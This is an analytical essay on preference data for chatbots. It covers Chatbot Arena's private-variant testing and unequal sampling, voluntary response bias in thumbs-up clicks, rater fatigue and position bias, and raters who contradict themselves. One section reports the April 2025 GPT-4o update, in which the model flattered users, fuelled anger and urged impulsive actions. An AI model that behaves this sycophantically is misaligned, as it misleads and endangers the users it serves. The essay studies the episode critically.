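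Meta's Llama 4 entry gave reason to doubt this. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly available version to the site.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It said the policy wasn't secret, because it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew about the option. Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that its earlier rules hadn't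 made this clear.

### Unequal sampling and retired models

The site also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. Singh and colleagues measured the largest share of a day's battles that any one model from each company took part in. It was 34% for Google and OpenAI, and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. With ten times as many battles, a score's standard error is about a third as large. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

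Companies whose models appear more often also get more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, because an early version of their claim put the share of open models at 8.8%, while Arena's own statistics put it at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings the researchers' estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

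Of the 243 public models in the audit, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Early removal can skew a model's score because visitors' requests change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that excels in Russian but was retired early keeps a score based mainly on English prompts.

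Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task and found that retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking. They gave the models very different strengths on the two tasks; in one pairing, a model won 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other. The simulation shows that retiring a model can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement distorted Arena's ranking.

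### Training on Arena data

A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the site sends to that model. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three. These prompts can help a company prepare for later ones, because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The questions people ask on Arena also differ from what other users might ask. Singh and colleagues mention that a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

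To measure how much the data help, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of the same size. Each copy then answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The team also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
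|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena objected that the experiment is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation was measured on other models and might not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data.

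The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help with the kinds of request people make on Arena, at least as judged by an AI. The researchers also conclude that the gain doesn't generalise, since MMLU scores fell slightly. This conclusion is less convincing, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test and wouldn't detect better open-ended answers to other kinds of request.

### What Arena changed

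The table lists the five recommendations from Singh and colleagues alongside Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developers can still withdraw private variants, and Arena shares their scores only with the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants | No number, only the limits of Arena's system |
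| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairs by how much a vote would reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Arena introduced the list in June 2025. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the rules, LMArena also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so outsiders could reproduce it. In the same month, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site improved its weighting of frequent and rare battles. The new weights widened the margins of error, which produced more ties.

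Arena made the change most relevant to lucky scores in September 2025. If a company has tested a model anonymously, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. Arena had planned to do this only when a company tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers more models but sets no specific number of votes and leaves unclear whether the old votes still count.

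Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the problem with Meta's entry. A company that wants a score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into battles, which reach people who came only to chat. These votes have counted since May, but Arena leaves out people who skip voting, so users still choose whether their preferences are included. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula, which corrects for the average effect.

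### Steady rankings, harsher ratings

Unlike a vote for one of two answers, a thumbs-down on a single answer depends on the user's idea of what is good enough, which can change.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to separate changes in the voters from changes in the models. They looked only at models that stayed the same throughout that period. For the same pair of models, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

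Individual voters became harsher over time, though the researchers could track them only by internet address. Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, because people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think standards rose as people got used to better models. If so, a developer who pools thumbs-down clicks from different years mixes different standards, while choices between two answers stay comparable for longer.

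### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said it took the problem seriously because of concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

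OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' clicks were used in training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct and safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI hasn't published the signal's weight, the number of clicks or how it turned them into scores.

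Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on a click-based signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If clicks have 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.74. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.60. The two tie at 30%, so a modest change in weights can reverse which answer the policy learns to give, even if neither signal has changed.

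OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch showed no cause for concern, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

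The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, training on those clicks makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores well on a test based on clicks. Anthropic's check with two reward models had a similar weakness.

### What OpenAI established and what it judged likely

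OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said flatly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model became overly supportive as a result. OpenAI was more cautious about the cause in its fuller account of 2 May.

| What OpenAI reports as fact | What OpenAI judges likely or possible |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal based on users' clicks | The clicks probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers |
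| It also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone | Each change may have contributed once OpenAI combined them |
| The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic | Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check |
| Memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases | OpenAI has no evidence that memory increases it broadly |

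OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the clicks to see whether the flattery disappeared. The episode is therefore strong evidence that positive user feedback can accompany a bad update, but weaker evidence that the clicks caused the flattery.

Clicks may have been part of the cause. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose sycophantic answers only about half the time, but they were judging replies to someone else's question. ChatGPT users read praise of their own ideas, which may be harder to resist.

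OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

### When satisfied users click more often

Clicks can mislead even if they are all sincere. Suppose 10,000 people use a chat service and half are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 1% of the others click thumbs-down, the developer receives 100 positive clicks and 50 negative ones. Two thirds of the clicks are positive, although only half of the users are satisfied. This is voluntary response bias, a form of selection bias in which people's willingness to answer depends on what they would say.

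The odds that a click is positive equal the odds that a user is satisfied, multiplied by the ratio of satisfied users' click rate to dissatisfied users' click rate. When satisfied users are twice as likely to click, the odds of a positive click are therefore double the odds that a user is satisfied.

| Users who are satisfied | Clicks that are positive |
|---|---|
| 30% | 46% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 82% |
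| 90% | 95% |

More data don't help here, just as they don't correct raters' shared preference for length. Ten million users would still give two thirds. OpenAI remarks that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That can be true of nearly every click even when the overall share is far from the true one.

Developers could use clicks to compare two versions of a model if the ratio between satisfied and dissatisfied users' click rates stayed the same, because the version with more satisfied users would always have the larger share of positive clicks. But an update can change that ratio. Suppose a flattering version lowers satisfaction from 50% to 45% of 10,000 users, but delights those who are still satisfied, so 3% of them click instead of 2%. If 1% of dissatisfied users click, as before, the developer gets 135 positive clicks and 55 negative ones. The positive share rises from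 67% to 71% even though satisfaction fell. OpenAI hasn't published click rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened with GPT-4o.

A developer who knew the two click rates could correct for them. In the original example, counting every thumbs-down twice would give the right answer. But the rates depend on how many silent users were satisfied, which the developer can't tell from the clicks. To find out, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users and persuade nearly all of them to answer.

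## Do people tire of repeated choices? Three measured cases

Hired raters answer nearly every comparison they receive, so they avoid the problem of silent users. But some of them make thousands of comparisons, and the thousandth answer counts as much in training as the first. Designers who breed pictures by eye usually stop after 10 or 20 generations. This shows when people give up, but not how well they choose before then.

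A good test of fatigue would randomly assign raters to see the same pair of answers early or late in a session, then compare both groups' choices with those of careful, rested judges. Three large studies of other repetitive work each meet part of this standard. One found a small change over 50 items, another found very little change over 30 choices, and the third found very little over several months.

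### Fifty tweets in a row

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) used labels from 908 Americans on the research platform Prolific. Each person read a batch of 50 tweets and judged whether each contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Fifteen people labeled each batch, which gave 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets.

People flagged tweets less often when they came later in the sequence. On the fitted trend, the fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language. Overall, people labeled roughly 30% of tweets as hate speech and 56% as offensive language.

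Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause, but they can't test this. After 40 nasty tweets, a mildly nasty one may look harmless even to an alert rater. Raters may also improve with practice. The study has no correct answers to check the labels against, so a fall in the number of labels doesn't show that the later ones were worse.

Another problem is that the researchers shuffled each batch of tweets only once. All 15 people saw the same order, so the trend compares the 60 tweets that came first in their batches with 60 different tweets that came last. If the last ones happened to be milder, the labels would fall even if nobody got tired.

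Shuffling makes a large imbalance unlikely, but the trend is small enough that a small imbalance could produce it. The published margins of error are also about right only if all 44,550 annotations were independent, and 15 people's labels for the same tweet are not. If differences between tweets account for 30% of the variation in labels, the margins should be about 2.3 times as wide. The trend for offensive language would still stand out from chance, but the trend for hate speech would not.

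Part of the experiment avoids the problem of the fixed order. One group judged all 50 tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language, while another group did the reverse. According to Beck and colleagues' published coefficients, people called about 59% of tweets offensive when they judged offensive language in the first round and 54% when they judged it in the second. For hate speech, the figures were 33% and 32%. This is consistent with fatigue, at least for offensive language, but people in the second round were rereading tweets they had already seen, and each group had only about 180 members.

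### Thirty choices between candidates

Choices between candidates are closer to the comparisons that train AI systems. In 2015, political scientists ran six online surveys in which people chose between two hypothetical candidates for US president, 30 times in a row. Five reached 4,921 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The sixth reached 1,613 people from a commercial survey panel.

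Each pair of candidates appeared in a table of between 4 and 20 facts, such as religion, income and favourite sport. Every table included education and party, and the software set these facts at random. This let the researchers measure attention without needing right answers. Education and party should keep influencing people's choices if they read the tables, but will explain less of the variation in those choices if people start to click at random.

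| Choice | Share of variation explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.104 | 0.091 to 0.118 |
| 2nd | 0.079 | 0.068 to 0.092 |
| 30th | 0.075 | 0.063 to 0.087 |

These figures come from Mechanical Turk, and the commercial panel showed the same stability. Nearly all of the drop came between the first and second choices, which is too early for fatigue to explain it.

If a share *e* of people's answers become random, the influence of each fact shrinks to 1 − *e* of its former size, and the variation explained shrinks to (1 − *e*)² of its former size. The fall from 0.079 to 0.075 would therefore correspond to about 2.6% of answers becoming random over 28 further choices. The intervals overlap so much that the true figure could easily be zero.

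This is the strongest evidence that people can make a few dozen choices without becoming careless. Very few people on Mechanical Turk dropped out, so the result can't be due to tired respondents leaving. Education and other facts, such as age and military service, also kept most of their influence, which would not have happened if tired respondents had been voting on party alone. The researchers warn that people may tire sooner when the choices are less familiar or more complex. Most Americans already know how they feel about the two parties, but a rater comparing two explanations of a tax rule has to work out which is better.

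### Nine million annotations, and the workers who left

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed Mechanical Turk workers for months as they made about nine million image annotations. Some workers described parts of an image, some wrote questions and answers about it, and others checked whether those questions and answers were right. The busiest 1% of the description writers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

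The researchers measured each worker's accuracy against the majority vote of other workers. They compared accuracy at the start and end of each worker's time on the job, but only for workers who had completed at least 100 tasks.

| Task | Workers included | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
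| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the table leaves out three-quarters of the people who described images and about 95% of those who did the other two kinds of task. It includes only workers who completed at least a hundred tasks, which took five to seven hours, so it misses anyone who tired and quit sooner. The workers who stayed produced between 66% and 94.5% of the annotations, depending on the kind of task. The result therefore fairly describes most of the data, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary person would stay accurate if they had to continue.

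A follow-up experiment suggests that a stricter accuracy requirement affects who keeps working more than how carefully they work. Workers checked image descriptions, some of which had known answers, and the researchers varied how accurate they had to be to get paid. When workers could see their score and needed 96%, 200 out of 267 stopped after falling below it. When they needed only 70%, almost everyone continued. Average accuracy was about the same under both rules, at 93 to 95%.

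Suppose 100 raters start at 90% accuracy and half of them drop to 80% after three hours. If a contract keeps everyone working, the average falls to 85%, but if those 50 leave as soon as they tire, the average among the remaining raters is still 90%. Workers on Mechanical Turk could stop whenever they liked, so their steadiness is weak evidence about raters on a fixed shift.

The study also measured change over a worker's whole time on the task rather than within a day, so a worker who was attentive every morning and careless every evening could look stable.

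Accuracy checks can also miss satisficing. A few workers began writing sentences that were true of almost any picture, and other workers marked them as correct. Hata and colleagues found that about 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers did this. Accuracy checks also would not have shown that, across all the long-term workers, the share of two-word phrases that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions.

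### Comparing long answers

The people who checked questions and answers took about 4.5 seconds per item at first and less than 3.4 later. Comparing two answers from a chatbot takes much longer. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports an average of 79 seconds per comparison when people read the answers and 136 seconds when they listened to them. Anthropic's most prolific raters may have made about 6,500 comparisons each, which would take over 140 hours at 79 seconds per comparison.

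A worker can also see at a glance whether a description of a zebra is right or wrong. But a rater comparing two long answers has to remember the first while reading the second, may need to check facts, and often has no right answer to find. We can therefore infer little about this kind of reading from evidence that people can look at pictures for months without getting worse.

Broukhim and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on whether raters tire. They paid 106 Americans to rate pairs of chatbot answers and kept the 94 who passed an attention check. Each person judged 20 pairs in random order, giving every answer a mark from 1 to 100 and then choosing a winner or a tie. Sessions averaged 27 minutes for text and 47 for audio.

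Readers spent about 43% less time on the twentieth pair than on the first, according to the fitted trend, but their average marks stayed the same. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that readers were becoming more efficient rather than trying less.

A steady average mark is poor evidence that raters kept judging carefully. If the average is 70, a rater who stops reading and sets the slider near 70 each time leaves it unchanged. The attention check could not detect fatigue because it came at the start of the session, when nobody was tired. It would be better to measure whether people's later marks agreed with other raters' marks as well as their earlier ones did. Even then, comparing the first five pairs with the last five would leave a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed.

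An average can hide raters who barely distinguish between answers, as one of the team's own follow-ups shows. Twenty-two people heard the earlier part of each conversation read aloud in a single voice before rating the answers. Ten of them gave nearly the same mark to everything. Among the faster half, the marks did not detectably depend on which answer was being rated, so their speed was not a sign of efficiency. The researchers can't tell whether the single voice bored people or the sample was unlucky.

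*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators made simple two-way choices, which took 45 seconds each. With the paper's own method, in which people use sliders to show support and opposition, quality fell by only 0.03 an hour. But the paper doesn't define quality in this test or give a margin of error. Each method had only five annotators, so one or two unusual people could account for the difference. These figures are too weak to show that raters tire, or how fast.

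To measure how much fatigue adds to raters' inconsistency, we also need to know how inconsistent they are when rested. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons of AI answers three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. A person who chose one answer 80% of the time, with each choice independent of the last, would repeat her choice at that rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). So when a rater contradicts herself late in the day, fatigue may not be the cause.

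### Left and right, first and second

A rater who has stopped reading may still click the answer in a favourite position. Several studies have found that position affects choices, though they disagree on which position is chosen more often.

Broukhim and colleagues showed people the two answers one after the other, and people rated the second about 2.6 points higher. Voters on Arena favoured the answer on the left. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that annotators for an NVIDIA dataset preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%.

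Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations for their result. People may be more impressed by what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The annotators who made the choices also marked each answer separately, and those marks tend to favor the second answers too, which fits the idea that the second answers were better. But the annotators had both answers in front of them when they gave the marks, so position could have affected the marks as well.

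Swapping the answers is a more direct test. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two options reversed. On average, people's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time, so few of them can have depended on position.

None of these results shows whether position influences raters' choices more as a session goes on, but a developer could test this without extra labels or an answer key. If the software shuffles the sides, careful raters with no favourite side will pick the left-hand answer about half the time in every hour of work. If a tired rater clicks left without reading in 20% of comparisons, the left-hand share rises to 60%. Chance alone typically moves the share by 5 points in 100 comparisons and by 2.5 points in 400, so a few hundred comparisons from late in the session would be enough to reveal the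 habit.

### Two kinds of careless answer

If raters pick at random in a fifth of comparisons, as in the earlier example, a true preference of 75% for answer A over answer B falls to 70% in the data. The score gap shrinks by 23%, but A stays ahead. If tired raters instead pick the longer answer in that fifth, A wins 80% of the time when it is longer and 60% when it is shorter. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of preference.

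| Careful raters who prefer A | Random picks | Longer answer, A is longer | Longer answer, A is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 64% | 44% |
| 60% | 58% | 68% | 48% |
| 75% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 92% | 72% |

At a true preference of 55%, the better but shorter answer gets only 44% of the choices and loses.

In general, if a share *c* of answers are careless and go to the longer option, a shorter answer with a true preference of *p* loses whenever (1 − *c*) × *p* is below one half. Close pairs are therefore the most likely to be reversed. With 10% careless answers, the shorter answer loses if its true preference is below about 56%. This threshold rises to 62.5% with 20% careless answers and about 71% with 30%.

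Good evidence shows that raters prefer longer answers. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, raters gave longer answers higher marks, and the effect was stronger for text than for audio, perhaps because a listener can't see at a glance how long an answer is. But the study doesn't report whether raters relied more on length towards the end, so the calculation shows only how much harm this habit would do if tired raters had it.

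Fatigue could push raters in the same direction in other ways. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that people who work under the same stressful conditions may come to reward the same things. Averaging would then not remove their errors, and checks on agreement between raters would miss them. The paper acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from workers who label harmful content, and much less from people who rank answers.

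### When the hard pairs come last

Developers often make the rating task harder over time, sometimes without meaning to. As a model improves, its answers become more alike, and active pair selection may pick the pairs that are hardest to judge. If raters then agree less often, the drop can look like fatigue.

Suppose that 85% of careful raters prefer the same answer in each early pair, but only 60% do in each late pair. Two raters will agree on about 75% of the early pairs (0.85² + 0.15²) and 52% of the late ones (0.6² + 0.4²), even though nobody is tired. If the late pairs had been as easy as the early ones but a fifth of the late answers had been random, agreement would have fallen only to 66%. A moderate change in difficulty can therefore lower agreement more than a good deal of carelessness. Conversely, a developer who shows the hard pairs first may hide real fatigue.

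Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, tried to separate the two. Three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for the few that fitted none of these. Over seven batches, agreement fell from 92 to 60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Agreement varied little with a tweet's length or with how hard its language was to identify, so harder tweets are not an obvious explanation for the fall. But these are crude measures of difficulty, and most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, which can depend on irony.

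For two of the students, the average run of identical labels also grew as the work went on, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But given the dataset's overall mix of labels, even perfect labelling of tweets in random order would produce an average run of about 1.6, and a batch with more neutral tweets than usual could produce the longer runs.

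Agreement was most closely related to timing. It was 98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. The tool hid their labels from one another, but all three labelled a tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they were probably working side by side. If they talked about the tweets, the early agreement was artificially high, and part of the later fall came from working apart.

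### Random order, breaks and session limits

Beck and colleagues recommend showing items in random order until researchers understand order effects better. Random order spreads tired raters' answers evenly over the material, so that no one kind of pair gets most of them, though it doesn't make the raters less tired. The argument is sound, but it rests more on logic than on measurement.

Suppose that raters work for four hours and, in the last hour only, pick the longer answer regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons. If the comparisons are in random order, these choices make up 5% of the total for every kind of pair, and they reverse only true preferences for the shorter answer that are below about 53%. If the developer saves all the medical questions for the last hour, these choices make up 20% of the comparisons on those questions.

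Each rater needs a separate random order, or the study will have the same weakness as the tweet experiment. Developers who choose pairs as they go can't randomise everything, but they can mix a small set of fixed pairs into the work at random times and compare early and late answers on those pairs. This would separate the effect of difficulty from that of time spent working, but it would not separate fatigue from practice or familiarity, which also grow over a session.

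Randomly assigned breaks could help separate the effects of fatigue from those of practice. Rested raters would have as much practice as those who had worked straight through, so a difference between them would suggest fatigue. None of the studies above assigned breaks this way. Hata and colleagues suggest that workers stayed accurate partly because they could rest when they wanted, but they also cite earlier research in which people misjudged how long a rest they needed and did worse afterward. Breaks are cheap and probably sensible, but there is little evidence on how long they should be or whether raters should choose their own.

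The evidence for any particular session limit is also weak. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that sessions of up to an hour are workable, but their text sessions averaged less than half an hour, and they base the claim on average marks that a careless rater could have produced. They leave the question of when judgement gets worse to later research. The candidate surveys give better support for about 30 choices in a row, but those choices were easier.

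A strict limit also costs money. At 79 seconds per comparison, a half-hour session yields about 23 comparisons, so 100,000 comparisons would take around 4,400 sessions. Each new rater also has to learn the instructions before starting.

Developers can also make each comparison less work. For *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people compared pairs of images, about 750 per person in each two-week batch. Rating every pair on six criteria at once was tiring, so the researchers showed three randomly chosen criteria at a time. They report that this improved engagement, but it also halved the number of ratings from each pair.

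Existing datasets could settle some of these questions if they recorded more about the raters and their work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data often include the time of each answer but usually lack the rater's workload, breaks and time on task, and don't reliably identify the rater. Without knowing which answers came from the same rater, researchers can't put them in order and check whether that rater's last hour differed from the first.

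## Testing preference datasets for unstable raters

Some public datasets record which answers came from the same person, so researchers can check whether each person's answers are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran this kind of check on two such datasets. They argue that developers put great effort into combining raters' answers but rarely ask whether those answers express preferences at all.

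The concern comes from survey research. Converse reported in 1964 that on several political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Many seem to have had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater judging a chatbot's answers may do the same.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person scored the same response more than once.

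| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to answer | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
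| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty form | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not yet a firm one | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

When a rater constructs a preference while rating, a neutral reply can look balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which of these comes to mind. A polite reply to "Hello" doesn't raise a similar conflict.

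Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to help tell the types apart:

- **Temporal:** the rater judges the same item on different occasions. Low consistency suggests non-attitudes.
- **Framing:** the rater judges two versions of an item that differ only in wording. Low consistency suggests constructed preferences.
- **Order:** the rater judges the same options in a different order. Low consistency suggests satisficing.
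- **Cross-item:** the rater judges different items that involve the same value. Low consistency suggests that she has no settled position on it.

None of these tests can detect whether raters interpret a criterion differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test while judging different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters or comparing groups statistically to find such differences.

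### How often people contradicted themselves

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. In both datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

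Both figures include score differences that may have been justified. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts or the chatbot's answers weren't identical, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In 106 cases, people scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, but these cases are still part of the 36% counted as inconsistent.

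The stricter comparisons are more informative. In PRISM, 44 pairs had the same prompt, answer and model, but their scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference. They looked only at inconsistent pairs, so these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all answers.

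The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They present the classification of all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes as support for their categories, but they had partly defined non-attitudes by such content. If the reply to "Hello" appeared beside different alternatives each time, the rater may also have given it scores of 10, 50 and 100 because they were scoring it relative to those alternatives.

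PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The reactor prompts may not have been quite equivalent, because raters scored one of them 15 points higher on average. The higher-scoring prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other was about maximising power output. A pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of instability. The average scores for the two versions were only about one point apart, but 22% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart.

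### Removing half of the raters

To find out whether unstable raters affect the overall result, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure, which they applied only to PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same number of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within a theme as across the whole dataset.

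This measure doesn't use repeated items, and requests within a theme can differ in severity. For example, two raters might both give every harmless request a 0. The first gives every harmful request 100, while the second gives 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 depending on how bad it is. If half of all requests are harmful and a theme contains one of each severity, the first rater's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 0.15. The second rater counts as less consistent and has a lower average score (40 compared with 50), although neither rater has contradicted herself.

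Ghafouri and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. They split the raters at the median ratio, and the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. They write in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 is the gap between the two halves. Removing one of two equal halves shifts the mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

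The paper doesn't state how many raters this filter removed, but a split at the median implies about 50 of the 100. Its discussion refers to removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", which suggests a much smaller number.

The paper's other main result is that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a score above 50 as a vote for harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The researchers don't give the total number of prompts or explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

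The researchers also don't compare their filter with removing the same number of raters at random, but their published statistics allow a rough check for the average score. If their significance test used one average per rater, removing a random half of the raters would typically move the overall mean by only about 1.4 points, so a shift of 6.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Chance could explain more of the reversed verdicts, because panels of five are unreliable. If 60% of raters consider a request harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 32% of the time. Drawing many panels reduces this problem, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined the panels' verdicts into one.

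Filtering out inconsistent raters can also reverse a majority without changing anyone's answer. Suppose 55% of the more consistent half of raters and 35% of the other half consider a request harmful. Overall, 45% consider it harmful, so the request counts as acceptable. Once the developer removes the less consistent half, it counts as harmful. This corrects an error if the removed raters were answering at random, but creates selection bias if they held a more lenient view.

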